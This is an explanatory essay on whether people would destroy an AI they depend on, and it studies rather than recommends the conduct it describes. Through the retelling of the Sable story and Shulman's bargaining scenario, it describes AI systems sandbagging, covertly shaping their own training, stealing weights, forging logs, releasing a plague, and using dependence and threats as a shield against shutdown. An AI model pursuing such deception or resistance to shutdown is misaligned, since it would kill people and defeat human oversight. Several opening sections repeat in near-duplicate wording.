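# Would survivors of an AI attack destroy the infrastructure they need to recover?

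## The choice survivors would face

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. Proposals for stopping one mostly involve cutting it off from the chips, data centers, networks and electricity it runs on. Hospitals, food distributors, banks and emergency services depend on much of the same equipment. Suppose a rogue AI has killed a large part of humanity, but some governments still function and could bomb the data centers and power lines it needs. The bombing would also damage their own recovery infrastructure: the power, computing, communications, transport and medical systems that survivors need to stay alive and rebuild.

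If survivors would hold back from destroying an AI because they need the services it provides, an AI could make itself safer by becoming hard to do without. This protection can be called *dependence as a shield*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a milder version, in which an organization keeps both the legal authority and the physical access to shut a system down but finds it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. The paper doesn't treat this as inevitable. Independent backups, staff who remember how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures all make an interruption easier to withstand.

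### An old worry about machines

The idea that people might lose the ability to switch off their machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler called on people to destroy every machine immediately, in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, titled *Darwin among the Machines*. He argued that any objection that this was impossible proved that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

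Butler developed the argument further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machines. He translates the treatise that persuaded people to do it. Its writer grants that people stripped of all machines would be "extinct in six weeks", and so asks them to destroy only those they can spare. Even that would cause hardship, according to the chapter *The Machines—Concluded*, because the population has grown with the help of steam power. Rather than returning people to their earlier lives, suddenly losing steam would be like doubling the population overnight with no extra food. The Erewhonians still destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country.

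The best-known modern version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a long passage by Kaczynski that Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complex for people to make at all. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide". This happens without anyone handing power to the machines or the machines seizing it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but reluctantly admitted seeing some merit in the reasoning.

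In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined AI systems that seek influence and at first get it by being useful and looking harmless. People come to rely on them so much that they could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. At that point the systems no longer have a reason to behave. Reducing the dependence beforehand might be very expensive. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options. The workers could stop them from going back, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, counting the AI workers, would not want them to go back.

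Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces those contributions, human influence could shrink until the loss is effectively irreversible, without a moment of betrayal or a coordinated grab for power by any AI. Their worry is that institutions will no longer need people, whereas Kaczynski worried about people needing machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) has since criticized this scenario and others like it.

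All of these writers describe slow dependence in peacetime. Christiano doubted that there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, but a mass killing would be such a moment. Survivors would have far better reason to act than Butler's or Joy's readers, but they would also have fewer doctors, drivers and engineers left to take over the machines' work.

### Three kinds of dependence

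"The survivors depend on the AI" can mean at least three different things.

Survivors may depend on work the AI itself does, such as planning fuel deliveries, reading scans or designing the treatments that doctors give. However carefully people remove the AI, that work ends, and the services continue only if something else can do the job. That could be other software or a *manual fallback*, which means keeping a service going with people, paper or simpler machines. The AI could also stop working without anyone attacking it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores giving an AI the top objective of shutting itself down. It raises an awkward case in which containment works so well that the AI cannot shut itself down, and people come to depend on it, possibly for their existence. If the AI then found a way to shut down, they would lose everything it did for them.

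Survivors may depend on the data centers. A hospital's patient records can be stored on servers in the same building as the chips that run the AI, even if the records software doesn't use AI. A technician could shut down the AI and keep the records by disconnecting only the machines that run it, but a missile would destroy both.

Survivors would depend on the electrical grid, which supplies hospitals and water pumps as well as data centers. Damage to the grid can spread to many other services. Sienicki and Sienicki write that electricity supports communications, which in turn support logistics, finance, government and emergency response, and that logistics keep food and medicine moving. They cite modeling work in which networks that rely on each other fail more easily than the same networks would alone. They also warn that the models don't establish what would happen to any real country,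 since that depends on its actual connections and backups.

How much the survivors lose therefore depends partly on *separability*, which is how far someone can remove the AI without shutting down the services that share its hardware, power and networks.

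## The choice survivors would face

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. People who write about stopping one mostly discuss cutting off its access to chips, data centers, networks and electricity. Hospitals, food distributors, banks and emergency services run on much of the same equipment. Suppose a rogue AI has killed a large part of humanity, but some governments still function and could bomb the data centers and power lines it needs. They would also be bombing their own recovery infrastructure, meaning the power, computing, communications, transport and medical systems that survivors need to stay alive and rebuild.

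If the prospect of losing services they need would deter survivors from destroying an AI, the AI could make itself safer by becoming hard to do without. *Dependence as a shield* is the protection an AI gains when those who could destroy it would lose such services. A milder version could arise in any office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, and still find it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. The paper doesn't treat this as inevitable. Independent backups, staff who remember how to do the work and rehearsed procedures all make an interruption less disruptive.

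### An old worry about machines

The idea that people might lose the ability to switch their machines off is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler called on people to destroy every machine immediately. He argued that any objection that this was impossible proved their servitude had already begun.

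Butler developed the argument further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machines and translates the treatise that persuaded it to. The treatise's writer grants that people without any machines would be "extinct in six weeks", and so asks them to destroy only those they can spare. The chapter *The Machines—Concluded* explains that even this would cause hardship, because steam power has let the population grow. Suddenly losing it would be like doubling the population overnight with no extra food, rather than returning to life before steam. The Erewhonians still argue for several years over one kind of mangle, then destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country.

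The best-known modern version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a long passage by Kaczynski that Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complex for people to make at all. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide", even though nobody handed power to the machines and the machines didn't seize it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but reluctantly admitted to seeing some merit in the reasoning.

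In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a scenario in which AI systems seek influence and at first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. People come to rely on them until they could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. At that point the systems no longer have a reason to behave. Reducing the dependence beforehand might be very expensive. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options, the workers could stop them from going back, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would not want them to go back.

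In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces those contributions, human influence could shrink until the loss is effectively irreversible, without any AI making a coordinated grab for power. Unlike Kaczynski, who worried about people needing machines, Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions no longer needing people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) has since criticized the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and others like it.

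All of these writers describe slow dependence in peacetime. Christiano doubted there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, but a mass killing would create one. Survivors would have far better reason to act than Butler's or Joy's readers, but fewer doctors, drivers and engineers to take over the machines' work.

### Three kinds of dependence

"The survivors depend on the AI" can mean at least three different things.

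Survivors may depend on work the AI itself does, such as planning fuel deliveries, reading medical scans or designing treatments. However carefully they remove the AI, they will lose that work unless something else can do it, either other software or a *manual fallback*, which means keeping a service going with people, paper or simpler machines. The AI could also stop working on its own. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores giving an AI the top goal of shutting itself down. It describes a case in which containment is good enough to keep the AI from doing so, and people come to depend on it, possibly for their existence. If the AI then found a way to shut down, they would lose everything it did for them, without an attack by either side.

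Survivors may depend on the same data centers that run the AI. A hospital's patient records can sit on servers in the same building as the AI's chips, even if the records software doesn't use AI. A missile would destroy both, while a technician could disconnect the right machines and stop only the AI.

The same electrical grid supplies data centers, hospitals and water pumps, so damage to it can spread far. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that electricity supports communications, which support logistics, finance, government and emergency response, and that logistics keep food and medicine moving. They cite modeling work in which networks that rely on each other fail more easily than the same networks would alone. They warn that the models don't establish what would happen in any real country, since that depends on its actual connections and backups.

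How much the survivors lose therefore depends partly on *separability*, meaning how far they can remove the AI while keeping the services that share its hardware, power and networks running. Separability helps preserve services that share buildings and a power grid with the AI, but survivors would still lose the work the AI itself did.

Being able to isolate an AI system is also different from having a backup for it. Sienicki and Sienicki list the ability to isolate a system, the dependence of important functions on it, and the availability of independent fallback as separate factors. A grid operator might be able to unplug an AI in a minute but have nobody left who can balance the load by hand. A hospital might have paper forms for everything but not know which of its servers the AI is using. Spare capacity can even work against the survivors, because although extra copies of a service keep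 patients alive, extra copies of the AI make it harder to stop.

### From one building to the whole grid

A government's mildest option is to isolate a single facility by cutting its network links, revoking the AI's permissions or powering down its hardware. It could go further by shutting down groups of data centers, then severing networks across a country, then blacking out a region. These are all forms of *reversible shutdown*, since someone can later restore the connection or the power. Only the effect on equipment is reversible, because patients can die during a blackout. The most extreme option is a *strike*, the physical destruction of data centers, grids or networks, after which survivors must rebuild with whatever factories they have left.

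*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives some support for this ordering. It lists five things an AI needs to operate worldwide, roughly in order of the collateral damage from shutting each one down: data centers, networks, robots, production and, last, power. It reserves widespread power shutdown for the gravest of its three classes of response. But the ranking is rough because it combines how much a measure affects with how long the effect lasts. Destroying one remote data center could easily kill fewer people than a two-week regional blackout.

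How drastic survivors' measures would have to be depends on where the AI is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider an AI confined to data centers relatively straightforward to shut down. They consider one that has spread to personal computers much harder to stop, and are unsure whether anyone could do it. For that case, they suggest investigating shutting down parts of the electrical grid, pervasive cyber weapons, and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. An AI that had spread this widely would therefore push survivors toward the measures that hurt them most.

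One reason to prefer a strike to a reversible shutdown is that whoever restores the power may also restore the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before eliminating the threat puts everyone back roughly where they started. Destroyed infrastructure can't be switched back on, but a copy of the AI stored elsewhere could still be restored.

### When a strike would save lives

A government deciding whether to strike is comparing two sets of deaths, and the comparison fits on one line. A strike lowers expected deaths when

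**e × q × H > C**

Here *q* is the chance that the AI, if left running, will do further harm. *H* is the number of deaths this harm would cause, and *e* is the share of those deaths that a strike would prevent. *C* is the number of people who would die because the strike took away services they needed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that further harm would kill 50 million people (*H*), that a strike would prevent half of those deaths (*e* = 0.5), and that the loss of services would kill 3 million (*C*). If the survivors put *q* at 0.4, a strike would prevent 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 million = 10 million expected deaths and cause 3 million, so under the rule they should strike. If they put *q* at 0.1, it would prevent only 2.5 million, so they shouldn't. The threshold is *q* = *C* / (*e* × *H*), which is 0.12 here.

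On these numbers, survivors would need to be nearly 90 percent sure that the AI had finished killing for restraint to save lives in expectation. It would be hard to be that sure about a system that had just killed a large part of humanity. Different numbers would change this threshold, and survivors would not know *q* even to one decimal place.

The rule doesn't count people who have already died, because a strike can't bring them back. Their deaths do raise both *H* and *q*, because they are evidence that the AI can and will kill on this scale. In the closest published rule, Gruetzemacher suggests acting once the damage from an incident exceeds the damage the response itself would do. That threshold depends on the damage from the response, much as the threshold here depends on *C*. But Gruetzemacher's rule also counts damage already done, and a strike can save lives only by preventing future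 deaths.

*C* includes only extra deaths, so if a hospital has already lost its electricity for good, bombing the power line adds nothing to *C*.

The same arithmetic works for milder measures, each with its own *e* and *C*. If a reversible shutdown has *e* = 0.3 and *C* = 200,000 (also invented figures), then at *q* = 0.1 it averts 1.5 million expected deaths and is well worth doing, even though a strike isn't. A government that decides against bombing might therefore still shut the AI down. At *q* = 0.4 the shutdown averts 6 million expected deaths, for a net saving of 5.8 million, which is less than the strike's 7 million.

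The AI could make a strike less worthwhile by lowering *q* or *e*, or by raising *C*. It could lower *q* by persuading survivors that it has stopped, or that something else carried out the attack (establishing who or what did is the problem of *attribution*). In the original example, it would need to bring their estimate from 0.4 to below 0.12. It could lower *e* by putting copies of itself where bombs won't reach, and a strike that prevented less than 15 percent of the deaths would not be worthwhile. If a strike provoked a surviving copy into doing worse, *e* could even be negative. The AI could also raise *C* until the loss of services would kill more than 10 million people.

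Only raising *C* protects the AI through dependence. The other moves also protect it, and an outside observer would see the same result, because the bombers stay on the ground in every case. So when people decline to destroy something dangerous that they also rely on, their reliance may not be the reason. They may have thought that the danger had passed or that a strike would miss.

*C* might be high even if the AI didn't plan for it. Killing the nurses and engineers who would have done the machines' work by hand makes losing the machines more harmful, though it also leaves fewer people for the machines to keep alive.

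### Reasons the rule leaves out

Survivors wouldn't consider only expected deaths. Some leaders would want revenge for the people already dead, whom the rule ignores, and might order a strike even with *q* at 0.01 and *C* in the tens of millions.

Deterrence is a more calculating reason to accept a bad trade. A threat to destroy the AI's infrastructure is meant to prevent an attack by making it riskier for the AI. Once survivors face this choice, the threat has failed, but they may still want to carry it out so that other AI systems or governments believe the next one. Gruetzemacher notes that such threats need to be credible, and that an AI has less reason to believe them if carrying them out would be catastrophic for the people making them. Stocks of food, medicine and spare power equipment would make the strike more survivable and the threat more believable. Dependence on the infrastructure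 could therefore encourage an attack by making it look safe, even if the survivors went on to strike back.

Survivors might also distrust the information they need to estimate *q*, *e* and *C*, since much of it might pass through networks the AI can alter. The AI's promise to stop killing is weak evidence, because an AI that meant to continue would make the same promise. Its forecast that millions will die without its services is also weak evidence. Survivors who suspect manipulation might discount every argument for restraint, including the correct ones.

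The rule also adds up deaths as though one person were deciding for everybody. In practice, the country hosting the data centers might lose its hospitals in a strike, while another country faced the next attack and had little to lose from the bombing. Some people might side with the AI; Christiano expected many humans to sympathize with AI systems in such a conflict. Gruetzemacher observes that no single government can reach an AI spread across borders unless other governments cooperate or it violates their sovereignty. A single government could also undo an agreed shutdown by keeping a copy of the AI running or, if it had long-range missiles, strike against the wishes of all the others.

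## The Sable scenario: a plague that only the AI can treat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than humanity as a whole, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like current methods. Three chapters in the middle of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI that does so. For much of the story, Sable can kill a great many people but still needs humans to keep power plants and chip factories running. It solves this problem with a disease that makes the survivors depend on it.

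### The plot

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and leaves it to work on hard math problems overnight, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI) for 16 hours. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out, but it holds back to avoid attention. Galvanic then trains the model further on the night's successes. Sable has shaped its reasoning so that this training teaches later copies to follow its plan without Galvanic knowing. Galvanic's corporate customers start using those copies, which steal Sable's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and set up a central copy on 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors.

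Galvanic is also preparing a smaller public model called Sable-mini. In book passages that appear in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling, copies of Sable break into the company and overwrite Sable-mini's weights with the ones Sable wants. People later use this altered model as a doctor. Over the next five months, Sable gathers money, human helpers and access to biology labs, puts some advanced robots in a remote barn, and sabotages rival AI companies. It can't reach certain military labs that keep their computers off outside networks, and those labs might build a competitor.

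Sable still depends on industry run by people, so it wants a virus that lets it choose whom to save. It assigns the design to a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine and has been lobotomized to follow orders. The virus escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco, with help from a distracted security monitor and neighbors playing the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. Police arrest a researcher, who says he was trying to make a virus that cures diseases and that his AI suggested it, but the logs show that his open-source model repeatedly warned him against the plan.

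The infection feels like a mild cold. About a month later it causes 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of them, and those drugs are in short supply. (The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, describes hundreds of rare cancers instead.) Sable-mini can analyze a patient's genome for an hour and propose a personal cure, which robotic factories then make with new DNA-vaccine technology. People use every GPU in the world to run it, and human researchers halve the time per patient within a week.

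Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died. The toll is especially high among AI researchers, because many of them were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. With so many jobs empty, nobody resists automation any more. A year later the cancers come back despite treatment, and factories start producing humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving Galvanic's lab, while people and robots are still running the world together, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people.

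### Why Sable keeps people alive

Sable spares most of humanity because it needs workers. People who study AI disagree about whether a real AI would.

In a blog post, the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. People run the power plants, replace the parts that break and make the replacements. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes suppliers worldwide and engineers who carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. An AI might be able to work all this out, but it would have to practice to be sure, and an AI running its own chip factory would be much easier to spot than one lying about its goals. It could also try to coerce or persuade everyone with the right skills, but they are a large and scattered group.

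The argument assumes that the AI cares about its future. If it doesn't, it might kill everyone even if it would not survive either, although AI Impacts points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. A commenter objects that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines everyone on Earth dying at once, leaving behind a single chip that runs an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge chips and panels, first from nearby houses and later from big data centers, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs perhaps for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Byrnes grants that making new chips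 would take the AI a long time. But it could use slower machines that are much easier to build than those in today's factories, since it wouldn't need to keep costs down. The electrical grid would probably collapse within days or weeks of losing its operators, but an AI with its own solar panels wouldn't need it.

How much infrastructure must survive for the AI to rebuild depends largely on how many chips it needs. If one is enough, it could rebuild from almost anything that survives. If it needs a few thousand, it must start with a small data center, a private power supply and enough robots to maintain both, which is still a tiny fraction of the world's industry. Months before the plague, Sable has 2,000 GPUs and a barn containing robots. By Byrnes's reasoning, it may already have what it needs to outlive humanity.

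Sable might have kept people alive anyway. Rebuilding from scrap could take many years, during which a few angry survivors or a rival AI could find its small data center and blow it up. Billions of working people maintain the industry that Sable uses to reach superintelligence in three years, and they guard its hardware because they think the hardware is theirs.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when an AI population could keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 percent, and his median guess is 50 years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or be cheap to repair, and suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry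 vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of the industry's knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that's right, an AI could keep running after most of humanity died, as long as the people it needed survived. A virus that killed at random would kill chip engineers and grid operators too, but an AI that computes each patient's cure can decide whose cure works. Cotra also worries that the number of people needed will shrink. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, it could manage with a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly changed sides. Lee thinks an AI would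 still need far more people, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile, for example, to do the 1 percent of the job that the robot can't.

### Why the survivors leave it running

Under the rule in the previous section, a strike saves lives when *e* × *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. Sable's plan leads survivors to put *q*, the chance of further harm, near zero, because everyone blames a human researcher. It also makes *C*, the death toll from losing the AI's services, enormous, since everyone needs treatment.

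Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 7 billion people are left, that Sable would eventually kill all of them (*H*), that a strike would prevent half of those deaths (*e* = 0.5), and that 3 billion people would die if their treatment stopped (*C*). The threshold for *q* is then 3 / (0.5 × 7), or about 0.86. Survivors who were 80 percent sure that Sable meant to kill them all should still not strike, because a strike would avert 2.8 billion expected deaths and cause 3 billion. If they were certain, they should strike, because it would avert 3.5 billion deaths.

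On these numbers, the need for treatment protects Sable even if people suspect it a good deal, but not if they have proof. If nobody suspects it, *q* is zero and people have no reason to bomb its data centers, whether or not they need treatment. Sable therefore relies mainly on secrecy, and the cancers give it some protection if people become suspicious.

Secrecy also gets Sable cooperation that fear wouldn't. People think Sable is saving their lives, so they give it every GPU in the world, which incidentally leaves rival AI projects without chips, and they accept the robots that will replace them. If they knew Sable had caused the disease, they would see the cure as extortion and look for ways to stop complying.

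The insurance loses value over time, because *C* includes only the extra deaths a strike would cause. When the cancers return, some patients will die with or without Sable-mini. If treatment is by then saving only 1 billion people, the threshold for *q* falls to about 0.29. But Sable may also have copies and robots in so many places that a strike would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, or 700 million. The strike would kill 1 billion, so it wouldn't be justified even if *q* were 1. Sable therefore has to stay hidden, or at least needed for treatment, until it is hard to destroy.

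### Would anyone work out who did it?

Jakub Kraus doesn't believe that Sable could stay hidden. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus (2025) notes that the plague goes on for years without anybody suspecting an autonomous AI, and that intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and seriously implausible in a world where AI has reached Sable's level, because by then people would have lived through job losses, autonomous weapons, deepfake scams and perhaps bioterrorism, and would be more alert. The book's website addresses whether the world would be better prepared if the story started later. The short answer in its index is that "we can hope so."

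Kraus is surely right that somebody would suspect an AI. The arrested man says an AI put him up to it, and an AI cult is behind the bagpipes. The dead include a suspicious number of AI researchers, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, another review, describes them as the first people Sable targets. Above all, existing medicine can't handle the disease, while a recently released chatbot can cure it in an hour.

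But suspicion isn't enough to identify the attacker. The obvious suspect is the researcher's open-source model, and the logs appear to rule it out. Sable altered Galvanic's logs when it swapped Sable-mini's weights, so logs are not very reliable in this scenario, but the investigators don't know that. If they decided the logs were fake, they might ban open-source models and rely on Sable-mini even more. If they thought there was a 50 percent chance that an AI had designed the virus, and a 20 percent chance that such an AI, if it existed, was connected to Sable-mini, they would put the chance that an AI connected to Sable-mini designed the virus at 10 percent, far below the 86 percent in the example above.

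Better evidence might exist. Sable bribed researchers and funded questionable foreign labs, so some people know a little about what happened. If Galvanic had kept an offline copy of the Sable-mini it trained, comparing that copy with the one in use would reveal the swap. But someone would have to think of checking during a pandemic, and anyone who asked Sable-mini for help with the investigation would be asking the AI responsible for the plague.

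The Argument's reviewer finds a plan like Sable's more believable than Kraus does, and compares people trying to outwit a superintelligence to five-year-olds, who can't guess which clues will give them away when they try to outwit their parents. The comparison fits the last chapter of the story better than the plague, because Sable isn't yet a superintelligence when it releases the virus. It also doesn't know how to improve itself without changing its goals, and an AI with these limits could leave clues too.

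### Other ways to get the cures

If the survivors came to suspect Sable, they would want to know how much they needed it. The cancers make them depend on the AI's own work rather than on shared servers or power lines, so to do without Sable, they would need someone or something else to design the cures.

Lee's review of the book, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, argues that people facing a rogue AI could ask other AI models for advice. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. Lee adds that people could also copy a leading model and give the copies different goals. The contest would then be between the best AI and humans helped by the second-best AI. Collier's *More Was Possible* likewise objects that the book relies on a single superintelligence that other systems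 can't monitor or counter, and says little about why there would be only one.

In the story, Sable has guarded against this by corrupting its rivals' training runs, stirring up scandals at their companies and introducing subtle flaws into chips. The authors' website also defends it as partly realistic that no other AI is as smart as Sable. Still, Sable hasn't got into the isolated military labs, and it worries about what they might build. A government with one of those labs might have another AI that could treat the plague, unless it had given the lab's GPUs to Sable-mini along with all the others.

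Human laboratories wouldn't start from nothing either. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, more efficient mRNA design and better individualized cell therapies among the benefits of combining AI with biology. An op-ed on the website of the biotech company Earli describes researchers using AI to design cancer vaccines for the particular mutations in a patient's tumor, and Moderna and Merck have taken such vaccines into late-stage trials. Doctors in the story can already treat eight of the twelve cancers. If each patient gets only one cancer, those drugs could save many people once factories made enough of them, but they would save nobody if each patient gets all twelve, because the other four would still be fatal.

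Sable does have a head start, because it knows how the disease works. Lee argues that living things are too complex for even the cleverest mind to predict, so any mind must at some point run slow experiments. These would delay human scientists looking for a cure, but they would also have delayed Sable, which has to get a virus to cause a dozen cancers on schedule and then design a working treatment from an hour of computing. If biology is as hard to predict as Lee thinks, the plague itself is harder to believe than the survivors' dependence on the AI.

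Sable-mini also loses some of its advantage every time it treats someone. Each treatment produces a record of the patient's genome, the design of the cure and whether it worked. After a few million patients, scientists would have a very large set of examples to study or use to train another model. Researchers in the story already understand Sable-mini well enough to make it run twice as fast.

The survivors could use Sable-mini more cautiously by running it on machines with no connection to the outside. Staff could carry genomes in and designs out on a disk. At an hour per patient, one copy running day and night could handle 8,760 people a year, so treating 7.5 billion people in a year would take about 860,000 copies, or half that after the speedup. The survivors would have to disconnect whole data centers, but they could still get the cures. In the rule's terms, this would make it harder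 for the AI to do more harm while adding little to *C*.

But isolation has already failed once in the story. Sable had no direct internet access on its first night, yet it got its plan out through work that Galvanic used for further training. Accepting a cure designed by Sable would be much more dangerous, because doctors would put it into people's bodies. Scientists would have to check the designs, and if they could check them thoroughly, they might be close to making their own. A tenth of humanity dying in six months is about 4.5 million deaths a day, so an official who wanted to slow treatment because of a 10 percent suspicion would have a hard time defending the delay.

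Survivors could also try to stockpile cures. Each cure is for a single person, so they couldn't store them like antibiotics, but they could have Sable-mini design one for everybody alive and keep the files. Factories could then make the medicine without the AI. *C* would fall with every design they saved, and after a year or so they might need Sable-mini only for new babies and new strains of the virus.

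This works only if the cures last. In the story the cancers return after a year, and AI in Context mentions that the pandemic in the book comes in several waves. An AI that wanted to stay necessary would benefit from designing treatments that wear off. Doctors would struggle to prove that it had done so on purpose, because ordinary cancers come back too. A second source of treatment would help here as well, since Sable-mini's treatments would look suspicious if the other source's kept working.

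### The authors' answer to objections like these

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the scenario as a prediction. *Resources for Part II*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that each choice in the story may seem plausible, but the whole sequence becomes very unlikely after a few of them. They argue that many different paths lead to the same outcome. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats the best human players. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. The only part of the story they do predict is that humanity loses if companies and countries keep racing to build superintelligence.

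This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a flaw in the plague story is a flaw in the book's thesis. If investigators would have caught Sable, the authors can say that a cleverer AI would have done something else. Kraus doesn't accept that the AI would always find another way, because each obstacle in the story suggests a precaution that would make a takeover harder, such as better security at biology labs.

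The answer doesn't help with the narrower question of whether needing an AI would stop people from destroying it, because that depends on details of the story that the book's prediction doesn't rely on. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that this middle part of the story was chosen to give an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. In that version humanity still dies, but there is no plague, no doctor and no period in which Sable and the survivors need each other, so people never have to decide whether they could manage without the AI.

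## An AI that attacks openly and offers aid for surrender

Sable stays safe mainly because nobody knows it caused the plague. An AI might instead attack openly and tell the survivors what it wants from them. They would then know what to bomb, so the AI would have to give them a reason not to. It could threaten to kill more of them or offer to keep them alive.

### Threats, offers and rival governments

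In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described how such an AI might bargain. In his scenario, AI systems have secretly taken over the servers they run on and the software people use to monitor them, but people could still blow up the servers. To deter this, the AI systems need a weapon that takes a lot of thought but little equipment to make. Shulman suggests a pathogen, because nuclear weapons require centrifuges and uranium mines. Once the AI systems have shown that they could kill most people in every country, governments have to deal with them as they would a nuclear superpower. Governments might have planned to destroy the server farms if the AI systems misbehaved, but doing so could now get most of their citizens killed.

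The AI could also release a disease that kills after a short delay and give the countermeasure only to those who surrender. Shulman thinks large numbers of people, and even whole states, might give in as they watched others die. Their need for the AI's medicine would then protect it. A threat to release a second plague would also protect the AI, but through deterrence, as nuclear weapons protect a country, and it would work even on people who needed nothing from the AI.

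In return, the AI would want governments to leave it alone while it built robots and factories that could keep running without people. It could promise to treat humanity well afterwards. The promise might be true, but people would have a hard time telling.

Governments that distrust each other would be easier to bargain with. Shulman imagined that an AI originating in the United States might approach North Korea, China or Russia and offer technology to catch up with their rivals in exchange for workers and somewhere to build server farms. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check, and each government would know that if it refused, another might accept. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he could imagine the AI posing as the yakuza and asking for a server farm. Shulman replied that the AI could plausibly argue that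 it would give up very little by sparing its helpers. It could also threaten to assassinate leaders who refused.

Shulman compares such an AI to the conquistadors, who were far too few to defeat the Aztec empire by themselves. Most of the soldiers who overthrew it were local people who resented its rule, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them as well. An AI could manage with fewer allies if it made them better at fighting, for example by finding other countries' hidden nuclear submarines so that its allies could sink them first.

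Attacking this early is risky for the AI. Shulman expects it to stay hidden if it can, because its chips are easiest to find and destroy at the beginning, and because people who suspect nothing will build the robots for it. It might still attack early if it expected people to discover it or a newer AI to replace it.

### An AI that can do without the bargain

Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) describes an AI that prepares so thoroughly that it hardly matters whether governments accept its offer. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare rather than a prediction.

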